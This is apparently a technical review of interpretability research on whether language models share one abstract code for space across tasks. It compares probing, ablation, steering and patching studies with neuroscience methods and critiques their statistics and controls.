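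But neither result quite shows that the units are special. Any fixed direction has larger components on some units than on others, so its top units would recur, and would matter more than average, even after a random rotation. One could measure how much of the direction's squared length its top units hold. In a randomly rotated layer, the top 1% would hold about 8%. If they held 50% in the real model, those units would be a natural place to look for the variable the direction represents. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that working with the model's own coordinates may miss structure that other coordinates would reveal.

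### Reverse inference in brain research

Neuroscientists have argued about shared activity for much longer, and Martorell took his approach from them. In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found place cells in the hippocampus of rats. Other researchers later found boundary cells, which respond near the edges of an environment. Martorell got the idea of looking for border units from these cells.

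Those discoveries came from recording one neuron at a time. Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*, each containing a very large number of neurons. In *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex*, Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues (2009) had people judge physical distances and their own compatibility with others. Both tasks activated part of the parietal cortex, which Yamakawa and colleagues described as a common brain substrate.

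*Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* (Poldrack, 2011) discusses a related step called *reverse inference*, in which researchers infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. Critics object that this ignores how selectively the region responds to that process. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) gives the example of the amygdala. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala doesn't show that someone is afraid.

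Bayes' rule makes the objection precise:

odds after = odds before × P(active, if the process is at work) / P(active, if it isn't)

If the core units are active on 60% of the prompts that engage spatial reasoning and 40% of those that don't, the ratio is 1.5, so activity on a new prompt raises the probability that it engages spatial reasoning from 50% to 60%. If the figures are 60% and 55%, the probability rises only to 52%. Estimating the rate on non-spatial prompts requires a wide range of tasks, including schedules, arithmetic, personal reflections and riddles.

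By the formula, activity in a region is good evidence of a process if other processes rarely activate that region. This supports the view in *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) that it is overly pessimistic to conclude, as some researchers have, that all reverse inferences are invalid.

### Testing whether the code is shared

A meta-analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies found that activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is among the most common results in tasks of every kind. This weakens the main evidence for a view neuroscientists held for years, that people represent other people's pain with the same circuits as their own. That evidence was that both kinds of pain activate these two regions.

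Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested whether somatic and vicarious pain share a code. They applied painful heat to the arms and feet of 28 people, and also showed them pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries as their own. They read the scans with two sets of whole-brain weights, which work much like linear probes. One set came from earlier research on people's own pain, and they trained the other on responses to the pictures. The table shows how often each set distinguished high pain from low, where chance is 50%.

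| Weights | Own pain | Others' pain |
|---|---|---|
| For own pain | 100% | 32% |
| For others' pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differs significantly from guessing. Across 104,360 voxels, the two sets of weights had a correlation of −0.03, so they were almost at right angles, as in the two-unit example.

With 28 people, a weak common component could easily have gone undetected. The two conditions also differed in the stimulus as well as in whose pain it was, since one used heat on the skin and the other used pictures. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) notes that opioid-blocking drugs affect the brain's response to both kinds of pain, but adds that the shared activity may reflect arousal or negative feelings in general.

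Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review many studies that train a classifier on brain activity in one condition and test it in another. They argue that decoding a stimulus within each of two conditions isn't enough to show a shared representation, because one region may contain separate, intermingled groups of neurons for each condition. In one experiment, people either played rock, paper, scissors or watched the gestures. Classifiers could identify the gesture from activity in a parietal region in both conditions, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. In the reviewers' own experiment, several regions responded to both seeing and hearing objects, but only one represented the objects in a way that carried over from sound to sight.

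Researchers can record every unit in a language model separately, so they can rule out intermingled groups of units more easily than intermingled neurons in a voxel. Mixing within a single unit is still possible, so the same test is useful for models.

Sometimes a code does transfer between domains. *Old cortex, new contexts* (2013) proposed using pattern analysis to test whether the parietal cortex represents "close" friends and "close" places in analogous ways. Parkinson, Liu and Wheatley (2014), in *A Common Cortical Metric for Spatial, Temporal, and Social Distance*, ran such a test by training an algorithm on brain responses to distance in one domain and applying it to the others. Participants judged, for example, which of two people in photographs was more familiar to them, or which of two phrases, such as "decades from now", referred to an earlier time. According to National Geographic,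 the same kind of activity pattern encoded "far" in space, time and social relationships. This result is much stronger support for a common code than the overlap Yamakawa and colleagues found.

### Is the shared code spatial?

A code that transfers between two spatial tasks may not be a code for space. Parkinson and colleagues' result suggests a more general code, because it involves friendship and time, which aren't spatial.

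Research on *grid cells* raises the same issue. These neurons, which researchers first found in rats, fire at points that form a triangular lattice across the animal's surroundings. The lattice has six main directions, so the combined activity of many grid cells should vary with the direction of movement, θ, roughly as

signal = m + A cos(6(θ − φ))

where m is the average signal, A is the strength of the effect and φ is the orientation of the lattice. The signal has six peaks, 60 degrees apart, which fMRI can detect without isolating single cells.

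Researchers have looked for these peaks in spaces that aren't physical. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which people watched drawings of a bird whose neck and legs changed length. The ratio of the two changes served as a direction of travel. In animals, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, also fire in patterns that tile a range of sound frequencies, according to *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025). Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, report a robust six-fold pattern as people followed changes in emotion, from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to aroused. The pattern generalized from changing faces to sequences of phrases.

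The evidence is uneven. The vowel study found non-hexagonal dynamics, and *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) calls some of its evidence of grid-like activity incomplete.

The positive results could mean that the brain reuses a system for physical space to organise other knowledge, or that it has a general system for which physical space is just one application. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, favour the general system. Their learning algorithm groups similar inputs into clusters and has no mechanism specific to navigation. On navigation tasks, it developed representations like those of place and grid cells, because the locations are spread fairly evenly. On conceptual tasks, where examples are sparser and vary in more ways, the same algorithm produced less regular representations.

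Behavioural evidence leaves the same choice open. In *A Shared Spatial Mental Representation System for Navigation and Reasoning*, Munns and Hegarty (2025) gave people statements that related objects on two dimensions, such as "A is faster than B" and "B is louder than C", then asked them questions that required inference. People did equally well with spatial statements and non-spatial ones such as "A is smarter than B". Those who built more grid-like representations also tended to do better on some spatial abilities, including *path integration* (tracking one's position from one's own movements). Munns and Hegarty see this as consistent with a common spatial system. However, the results could also reflect a general ability to keep ordered relations in mind, and the correlation with spatial abilities could arise because people who do well on one demanding test tend to do well on others.

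If a language model's core units passed every cross-task test, including tests on questions about age or price, the model would have an abstract representation, but perhaps one of order or of progress towards a goal. That representation would be more general than a model of space, and calling it one would be misleading.

### When overlap is good evidence

Overlap can make a shared representation more likely, though these objections show that it can't prove one. Suppose overlap is 1.5 times as likely when two tasks share a representation as when they don't. One such result then raises the probability of a shared representation from 50% to 60%. Five independent results multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

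Independent results are difficult to get. If the word "left" causes all five overlaps, they count as one result. The tasks therefore need to vary in wording, subject and answer format, and each needs a non-spatial control that matches it in every other respect.

There is also some reason to start with a higher probability of a shared representation than one might think. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023) trained networks to answer many yes-or-no questions about the same few hidden variables. The input mixed the variables together, and each question drew a random boundary through the space of their values. The networks developed abstract representations, although the training did not aim at abstraction. Recovering the variables becomes useful as the number of questions grows, because the output layer can then answer each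 question with a different weighted sum.

Next-word prediction could have a similar effect, since predicting text about rooms, streets and board games requires distinguishing left from right. But the questions given to these networks were designed to depend on the same variables. A language model may represent "the bookshelf is on your right" and a coordinate in a grid as unrelated facts, especially if few texts connect them.

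### Training on the grid and testing in the library

The most direct test of Martorell's question would be to find a direction in the hidden states on the grid and apply it to the library without retraining. The direction could be the difference between the average hidden state for grids with the goal to the agent's right and the average for grids with the goal to its left. This is safer than training a probe, which can easily overfit a small sample.

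Suppose the library direction makes an angle θ with the grid direction. If the bookshelf's position is b, reading along the grid direction gives

reading = b × cos θ

plus noise and a constant. At 90 degrees, the reading contains nothing about the bookshelf, as in the two-unit example. At 60 degrees, it contains half the signal. Correlation would again be a better score than R². Unlike the average activity of the core units, this test asks whether the model represents right in the library as it does on the grid, not just whether the prompt is spatial.

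Kaplan and colleagues recommend testing transfer between conditions in both directions, because it can succeed in one and fail in the other. In a study of hand actions, a classifier trained on imagined actions recognized performed ones, but a classifier trained on performed actions didn't recognize imagined ones. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that the voxels that best separate stimuli within one condition may not carry the common code. The same could be true of units, so using the whole hidden state would be better than using only the units that did best on the grid.

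A failed transfer wouldn't be conclusive either. After the rock, paper, scissors study failed to match performed and observed actions, other researchers succeeded in the same part of the brain, perhaps because they chose voxels in a better way. The two tasks might also have the same structure but use different directions. Kaplan and colleagues mention a study in which people and monkeys showed similar relationships between their responses to different objects, although no one can match their brains voxel by voxel. Similarly, a model might space five grid columns equally along one direction and five library shelves equally along an unrelated one. Comparing the distances between positions would reveal the common structure, but the model would need a separate way to read each direction.

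If the transfer succeeded, vocabulary would again be the main alternative explanation, so the test scenes would have to describe the layout without the words "left" and "right". Even a direction that passed this test might play no part in the model's answers, because the test only reads the hidden state and doesn't check whether changing it would change the answers.

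## What happens when spatial representations are changed

Ablation, steering and patching can all help to show whether a model uses a spatial representation. Ablation, which silences units, supports the least specific conclusions. Steering, which pushes the hidden state along a chosen direction, supports more specific ones, and patching, which swaps in values from another prompt, supports the most specific.

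### Why a model may hold information it doesn't use

Suppose a tiny network plays the game on a single row of five columns. Its last hidden state has three units, whose values are the agent's column, the goal's column, and the goal's column minus the agent's. The network outputs RIGHT if the third unit is positive and LEFT if it is negative. The agent is in column 2 and the goal is in column 4.

| Change | Hidden state | Answer |
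|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4, 2) | RIGHT |
| Ablate unit 1 | (0, 4, 2) | RIGHT |
| Ablate unit 3 | (2, 4, 0) | Undecided |
| Steer unit 3 by −10 | (2, 4, −8) | LEFT |
| Patch unit 3 from a run with the agent in column 5 | (2, 4, −1) | LEFT |

A probe could read the agent's column perfectly from unit 1, but setting that unit to zero did not change the answer. An earlier layer had already used the column to compute the difference, so ablating the column in that layer would have affected the answer. A null result therefore applies only to the layers where the researchers intervened.

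It makes sense that large models carry unused information, because residual connections pass on whatever later layers don't remove, and each token's hidden state also supplies information for later tokens. For example, the agent's column may no longer matter for this move but still help with the next one.

Damage from an ablation is also hard to interpret. The model may fail only because zeros in unusual places make the hidden state unlike anything it encountered in training. Steering is a more specific test, because the answer has to change in a chosen way, but a large enough change to the hidden state can produce that answer without resembling anything the model normally does. In the table, steering gives unit 3 a value of −8, although no two columns are more than 4 apart. Patching avoids this problem by using a value the model produced itself. It is most informative when researchers replace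 only the part that supposedly holds the position, because replacing the whole hidden state also copies everything else that differs between the prompts.

### Silencing the core units

Martorell set groups of units to zero while LLaMA-3.1-8B played the grid game with JSON coordinates.

| Units set to zero | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59% |
| The 286 core units for correct moves | 100 | 55% |
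| The core units for the agent's position | 50 | 62% |
| All units that correlate with correct moves in JSON (59.7% of the model) | 10 | No coherent answers |

He concludes that the abstract units are a minor part of the model's spatial system and that units specific to each format are enough for this task.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. The standard error of the difference between 55% and 59% is

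√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 100) = 0.07

so the 95% interval is −4 points, give or take about 14. Silencing the core units could have cost the model 18 points or gained it 10. For the position units, the interval is +3 points, give or take 17. The two sets of JSON trials with the unaltered model differed by 7 points, which is more than the difference Martorell attributes to the ablation.

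With 100 trials per condition, a drop in success rate had to be at least about 20 points to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. For a true drop of 4 points to have the same chance, each condition would need about 2,400 trials. The results do rule out that the model depends entirely on the core units, because without them it still succeeded far more often than an agent that moves at random, which reaches the goal about 10% of the time.

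The probability the model gives to correct moves would be a more sensitive measure. One could run the model on the same few hundred grid states with and without the core units, and compare the probabilities state by state. This would remove the variation between trials and reveal changes too small to alter the chosen move.

The last row of the table is weak evidence about space, because zeroing any 78,000 of a model's 131,072 units would probably leave it unable to answer. The model also failed to answer when Martorell removed only the JSON-correlated units in layers 12 to 22, but more than half the units in those layers may correlate with correct moves too. He did not run a control that zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen units.

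A more serious gap is that Martorell did not run an ablation on the everyday questions. The model does best with JSON, and JSON also has the most format-specific units that track correct moves, so the model should rely least on abstract units there. If the 286 units process spatial information whatever the task, silencing them should do more harm in the library than with JSON. Martorell could have asked spatial and non-spatial questions of similar difficulty, with the units active and then silenced, and checked whether accuracy fell mainly on the spatial ones.

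### Why silencing units may have little effect

Even a much larger experiment might have found no drop, because 286 units are a very small part of the model. If all of them were in layers 12 to 22, there would be 26 per layer, or 0.6% of each hidden state. If the model represented the correct move along a direction with equal weights on all 4,096 units, zeroing 26 of them would weaken the signal by 0.6%. If the direction were random and the 26 units were those with the largest weights, the signal would fall by about 6%. In either case, the model could rely completely on the direction and hardly be affected by the zeroing.

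Removing the direction itself would be a better test. If v is a direction of length 1, one can subtract the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This removes the whole signal along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

The model may also hold the same information in several places. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found signs of this in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They deleted, one at a time, sparse autoencoder features that each respond to one word and its variants, and measured the model's score for that word. In 31 of 32 layers, the score fell significantly more than when they deleted control features. But for 97.7% of the features, the word's rank among the model's predictions, read off at the same layer, stayed within twice its earlier value. Cho and colleagues infer that other features make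 up for the missing one.

The redundancy may partly reflect the choice of autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, with two other kinds of autoencoder, the word kept its rank in this sense for only 68% to 71% of the features. Another limitation is that these features are about words, not space. Still, the LLaMA result shows that a deletion can reliably lower a score while barely changing which words the model favours. Such an effect could easily fail to show up in Martorell's success rate.

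Another possibility is that later layers restore what the ablation removes. The coordinates are still in the prompt, so after the model loses a value in layer 14, layer 15 can read them again and recompute it. Cho and colleagues found that deletions in the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter. This would make sense if later layers repair some of the earlier damage, although the early deletions also disturbed the layers after them more than the late ones did.

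Finally, the core units may reflect the model's decision without influencing it, in which case silencing them wouldn't change the move. This would be likely if they track the model's confidence.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. If two groups of units are backups for each other, removing either alone would do little harm, but removing both would do a lot. If later layers restore the zeroed values, the same information should reappear within a few layers, in those units or in others. If the units only reflect the decision, even replacing their values with those from a prompt where the model chose a different move should have no effect.

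### Patching and ablation in movement programs

An and colleagues patched hidden states on their movement programs, in which the model has to give the final coordinates after a series of instructions. They paired each program with a version that had one instruction reversed, such as "move right" in place of "move left", and kept pairs whose final positions were 3 to 10 units apart. They ran both versions, copied activations at one layer from the altered version into the original, and let the model finish. The output shifted towards the altered version's answer, most strongly when they patched layers 14–18 and minimally in the final layers.

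They give no figures for how often the model's answer changed. They also don't say which tokens they patched, and the expected pattern depends on that choice.

| Tokens patched | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| All tokens | Complete at every layer, because the rest of the run is identical to the second program's |
| Only the changed word | Complete near the input, then weaker as layers pass its information on to other tokens |
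| Only the last token | Weak near the input, then complete in the final layers, where the answer is already in place |

None of these produces a peak in the middle. The patch may have covered tokens between the changed word and the end, where the model could keep a running position, or it may have covered only part of the hidden state. Without that detail, the peak is weak evidence about where the model stores the position. The patch could also have carried the word "right" rather than a position the model had computed from it.

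In the second intervention, an ablation, An and colleagues set the most important spatial features of their sparse autoencoders to zero and converted the result back into a hidden state. They report that this reduced accuracy by 29% on the orientation questions and 14.5% on the movement programs, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

The 29% drop must be relative, because no model got more than 28% of the orientation questions right in any language. A relative drop of 29% would lower that to about 20%, or from 56 correct answers out of 200 to 40. The 14.5% drop is probably relative too, which would lower accuracy on movement programs from 62% to 53%. If the results before and after the change are treated as separate samples of 200 questions, the 95% intervals for these drops are 8 ± 8 and 9 ± 10 percentage points. Comparing the results question by question might be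 more precise, but neither drop is large enough to be convincing by itself.

The orientation result is particularly hard to explain as damage to a spatial representation, because the model was barely above chance before the ablation and the probes couldn't read the heading. An and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to hold the heading as a variable that can be manipulated. The removed features may instead have affected which direction the model tends to guess, since its errors tend to be common answers such as north and east.

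The way the features were chosen also makes some drop likely. They were ranked by gradient × activation, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature were missing. Removing the top-ranked features should therefore affect the answers whatever those features represent. A fair control would remove non-spatial features with equally high scores.

These tools could also test the claim that different spatial tasks use largely distinct features, which is based on the 12–18% overlap. One could remove the features selected for relations between objects and measure accuracy on movement programs, then do the reverse. If each removal reduced accuracy only on the task its features were selected for, the claim would have causal support. If each removal reduced accuracy equally on both tasks, but not on a non-spatial task, the low overlap would be misleading.

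### Moving cities on the model's map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out an early test of whether language models use their geography. They worked with two small models, one of which, GPT-Neo, has 1.3 billion weights. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden state, then edited the hidden state until the probe's reading moved. If L is the probe's error, each step of the edit is

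h ← h − ∂L/∂h

which brings the reading closer to the city's true location. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it pushes the reading away.

In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the hidden state of the city's last token in layer 12, in 80 steps. Moving the location read from this state closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already using nearly all the location information it could, so only removing that information had a large effect.

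The two edits differ in strength, however. Suppose the probe is linear, its error is 5 degrees, and the edit uses squared error. If each step towards the truth shrinks the error by 10%, the error is about 0.001 degrees after 80 steps, and the hidden state has almost stopped moving. If each step away from the truth increases the error by 10%, the error exceeds 10,000 degrees after 80 steps, while latitude only goes up to 90. A hidden state changed this much might disrupt the model regardless of what information it held before. A control would be to push the hidden state equally far along directions unrelated to location. In a different test, Chen and colleagues did find that random noise had no effect.

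A more informative result came from a classifier trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Editing Tokyo's hidden state until the probe decoded it as Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea. General damage to the hidden state would be unlikely to favour one continent in this way. But the changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer, and its predictions are not GPT-Neo's own output.

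The result also doesn't show that the model uses coordinates. Barenholtz's results suggest that the probe may mostly detect countries or continents, in which case an edit along its direction would strengthen "South America" and weaken "Asia". Questions about Tokyo that never mention a country, such as whether January is warm there, could help test this. If a single edit consistently changed the model's answers about the country, the season and the time zone, the model would be using something closer to a location.

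### Steering towards "above" and "behind"

Tehenan and colleagues studied everyday spatial relations rather than real places. They gave LLaMA-3.2-3B, a smaller relative of Martorell's model, sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the last token before the full stop. Because the sentence states the relation, this result shows only that the model carried that information forward to the last token.

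They were more interested in how the six directions relate to one another. In ordinary space, left is the opposite of right and at right angles to above. Tehenan and colleagues compared the directions in the full hidden state and again after *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The table gives the results for layer 24. A value of 1 means that two directions are exact opposites, and 0 means that they are at right angles. (The researchers report positive cosines for pairs they call opposite, so they presumably reversed one direction in each pair.)

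| Pair | Opposition in the full space | Opposition after PCA | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 0.964 | 0.997 | 100% / 79% |
| Above / below | 0.447 | 0.978 | 100% / 100% |
| In front / behind | 0.113 | 0.995 | 62% / 5% |

After PCA, all three pairs look like the axes of a room. In the full space, only left and right do.

### How PCA tidies the geometry

Much of this neatness comes from PCA, because the researchers fitted it to the relation directions themselves. Suppose six directions have length 1 and are related only within their pairs, with the oppositions in the table's second column. The variation along the line between a pair's members is then 1 + c, where c is their opposition. This gives 1.96, 1.45 and 1.11 for the three pairs. The variation along any axis at right angles to all three lines is at most 1 − 0.113 = 0.89.

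PCA would therefore keep only those three lines. Within them, the members of each pair are perfect opposites, and the three pairs are at right angles to one another. The opposition between "in front" and "behind" rises to 1, from 0.113 in the full space, where the two are almost unrelated.

Even the 0.113 may not be evidence of opposition. Tehenan and colleagues describe each probe's direction as roughly the average for one relation minus the average for the others. If six relations were equally distinct and had no geometry, any two of these directions would still have an opposition of 0.2, because each relation is part of what the others subtract. By that standard, left/right and above/below are clearly opposed, but in front/behind is not.

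PCA has a similar effect on combined directions. If directions add up as they do in space, the direction for "diagonally above and right" should match the sum of "above" and "right". For four such diagonals, the average cosine similarity was 0.40 in the full space and 0.99 after PCA reduced it to two dimensions. A cosine of 0.40 means 16% of the diagonal's squared length lies along the sum, and PCA removed nearly all of the rest.

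After reduction, all four diagonals pointed within 8.4 degrees of the predicted sum. A random direction in a plane would do so about 5% of the time, so the match in all four cases is not due to chance. But the sentence contains both "above" and "right", and a hidden state that only recorded which of these words had appeared would show the same pattern. Sentences that imply a relation without naming it, such as "The cup is resting on the table", would be a better test.

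### What the steering changed

To test steering, Tehenan and colleagues converted the six reduced directions back into full hidden states. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these states at the last token before it answered. They counted an attempt as a success if the answer contained the chosen relation. Of 600 attempts, 74.3% succeeded.

The failures fit poorly with a spatial map. If the model used one axis for depth, steering along it in one direction should produce "in front" and in the other "behind", but steering toward "behind" succeeded only 5% of the time. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse. The neat geometry after PCA didn't predict this failure. The geometry in the full space was a better indicator, since in front/behind was the only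 pair with almost no opposition there.

The successes also don't prove that steering changed the model's representation of the scene. Adding a direction that separates sentences containing "above" from other sentences may only make the word "above" more likely, particularly when researchers add it just before the answer. Asking about the same scene in other ways could distinguish these two effects. The example below starts from "The cup is to the left of the table" and steers towards "above".

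| Question after steering | If the model now represents the cup as above the table | If steering only promotes the word |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the cup relative to the table? | Above | Above |
| Where is the table relative to the cup? | Below | Above |
| Which of the two is higher? | The cup | No consistent change |

Tehenan and colleagues asked only the first kind of question, which can't distinguish between the two explanations. Answers to the second and third kinds would also begin to show whether one representation serves several tasks.

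### Training an intervention on one task and testing it on another

In all of these experiments, researchers changed the representations and tested the effects within one kind of task. If a language model has an abstract model of space, a change that researchers learn to make in one task should have the corresponding effect in another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran this kind of test in *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, though not for physical space.

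Steele and colleagues studied how models keep different versions of the facts apart. A prompt might state that a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and later mention the cup without specifying which version. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts "mental spaces". Steele and colleagues used nine ways of introducing a mental space, including paintings, beliefs, dreams, films and the past, and asked whether a model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

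Their intervention was patching restricted to a *subspace*, a small set of directions. If P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, the patched hidden state is

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

where h_donor comes from another prompt. Training selects the subspace so that patching it switches the answer from the real colour to the other one. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching along a random direction, or along one the researchers built from the difference between average activations, switched the answer 58% of the time. One trained direction switched it 88% of the time, two 97%, and four or more 100%.

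The researchers then trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context and used it on another. On a scale where 1 is the result within the same kind, transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.71 in Falcon3-3B and 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b. A subspace trained only on beliefs could therefore also control counterfactuals. But two of the three models barely passed the researchers' threshold of 0.70, and random directions have a large effect. If Qwen's 0.73 is a plain switching rate and random eight-dimensional subspaces also reach 58%, transfer is only about a third of the way from that random baseline to full control.

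Another result from Steele and colleagues shows why researchers need to ask more than one question per scene. They had models report an object's colour and also apply a rule that assigned objects to recipients by colour. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but had almost no effect on the recipient. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the recipient did the reverse. If both answers depended on a single representation of the colour, changing it should have changed both. However, the interventions may have come after the model had already used the colour to determine the recipient, so an earlier layer could still hold such a representation.

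### The same test for left and right

To apply this method to Martorell's question, one would train a subspace on the grid so that patching it from a prompt with the goal on the right into one with the goal on the left switches the answer from LEFT to RIGHT. One would then use the same subspace on everyday scenes without retraining it.

The scenes should avoid the words "left" and "right", and the answers should be objects. For example, the prompt that receives the patch could be "The table is at nine o'clock and the bookshelf is at three o'clock. You reach towards nine o'clock and touch the". The donor prompt could have a lamp at nine o'clock and a piano at three, and end with reaching towards three.

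| What the grid subspace carries | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| The side, in a form the model also uses here | Bookshelf |
| The word the model is about to produce | Piano |
| Something the model uses only on the grid | Table |

The first two rows differ because the two prompts use different furniture. If both scenes had a table and a bookshelf, the answer would be "bookshelf" whether the patch carried a side or a word.

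The experiment would compare the results with those from random subspaces of the same size, because random subspaces switched more than half the answers in Qwen. It would also compare them with those from a subspace trained on a non-spatial choice, such as which of two people is older. If the age subspace worked equally well, the model might be using a general code for choosing between two options. Training a subspace in the library and testing it on the grid would show whether it also transfers in that direction.

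A failure at one layer wouldn't be conclusive, because the grid answer and the library answer may depend on a common representation in layer 15 and on separate ones by layer 25. The test would therefore have to cover many layers. It should include trained subspaces as well as simple differences between averages, because Steele and colleagues found that the simple directions did no better than random ones, even within a single kind of context.

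## Models trained from scratch on known worlds

Nobody knows exactly what LLaMA-3.1-8B's training text contained about libraries and grids, so it is hard to tell whether a given answer needs a map or only familiar phrases. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a small world, generating all the training text from it and training a model from scratch. They know the true map, and they control how well a shortcut would work on the training text. They can also enlarge the world or add new places afterwards and test the model again.

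### Walks on a 4×4 grid

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 small (124 million weights) on descriptions of walks through 4×4 grids, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc". Each cell has a random two-letter name, and the names change with every grid, so the model can't memorise a map during training and has to infer the layout from each walk.

Baumgartner and colleagues compared three models. The random-walk model learned to predict every step of a 120-step random walk. The shortest-path model received a walk that visited all 16 cells exactly once, and then had to give the shortest path between two of them. The third model was a copy of the shortest-path model that they trained further (*fine-tuned*) on the same kind of question, but with the question placed after a random walk of 10 to 50 steps.

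| | Random-walk model | Shortest-path model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own task | Over 96% after 30 steps | 100% | Over 97% |
| Accuracy on 5×5 grids | 98.3% (one step) | 3.6% (edge to edge) | 78% (edge to edge), 42% (average) |
| Layers that need the earlier direction words | Up to about layer 8 | All 12 | All 12 |

The 98.3% and the 3.6% measure different things, because the random-walk model only has to name one legal step, while crossing a 5×5 grid from one edge to the other takes at least four. A model that got each step right about 44% of the time would complete 3.6% of four-step paths. One-step accuracy is also a lenient test, because going back the way one came is always legal, so a model that only did that would score 100% without any map.

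Baumgartner and colleagues looked for this habit. After two or three steps, the random-walk model was always right and slightly preferred turning back. Around step 11, its accuracy fell to 71%, roughly what random choice would give, since on average three in four directions keep the walker on a 4×4 grid. Beyond 30 steps, its accuracy was over 96% and the preference for turning back had nearly vanished, so the model must be using something else on long walks.

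Loops test whether the model can combine directions. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the only correct next cell is aa, and the model has to combine all four directions to predict it. Baumgartner and colleagues zeroed the hidden states of the earlier direction words at one layer at a time. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the model had moved all the information needed to predict the cell into the hidden states of the other words.

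Linear probes gave a matching result. The R² for a cell's coordinates rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8, and the directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles. The walker's column is its starting column plus the number of EASTs minus the number of WESTs. A weighted sum of the input could compute the difference between EASTs and WESTs, so the map only partly meets Li and colleagues' condition for a learned world model. But the starting column isn't in the text, so the model has to infer it from how far the walk extends in each direction.

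Baumgartner and colleagues patched the direction by copying the output of layer 1's attention heads from a walk that had just gone one way into a walk that had gone another. In 97.4% of trials, the model followed the copied direction from its own current cell. In 2.2%, it named the cell from the other walk. So the model has a code for "one step east" that works from any cell, which is part of what a reusable map requires. The researchers didn't edit the coordinates to see whether the answers changed to match.

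The shortest-path model seems to work differently. Its representations of cells that mirror each other across the middle of the grid were almost identical, at least along the main axes of variation. Mirrored cells need opposite moves, so the model must use other information to tell north from south. This fits the ablations, in which its accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer. But the researchers ablated the random-walk model on loops and the others on shortest paths, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the contrast.

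Its failure on larger grids is also ambiguous. It scored 0% whenever the opening walk was longer or shorter than in training, which suggests that unfamiliar input can make it fail for reasons unrelated to maps. Fine-tuning helped a great deal here, but the model still depended on direction words. Even fine-tuning, however, penalized only errors in the shortest path, not errors in predicting the random walk. The result therefore doesn't rule out that random walks can turn one method into the other.

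### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had already compared random walks with shortest paths on a real street map. They generated routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and trained GPT-2-style models to predict each turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. They also generated a third set, "noisy" shortest paths, by randomly altering the street lengths to mimic traffic.

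Nearly all of the models' predicted turns were legal, but Vafa and colleagues argue that this proves little. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They proposed two stricter tests. *Compression* checks that the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. *Distinction* checks that the model allows different continuations, where it should, after routes that lead to different situations. A perfect model scores 1 on each.

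| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns forced | 0% | 0% | 51% |

In the last two rows, the forced turn is the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The model's training routes averaged about 41 tokens, or some 38 turns, so about 32% of routes would contain at least one detour. The 30-point drop therefore means that nearly every route with a detour failed.

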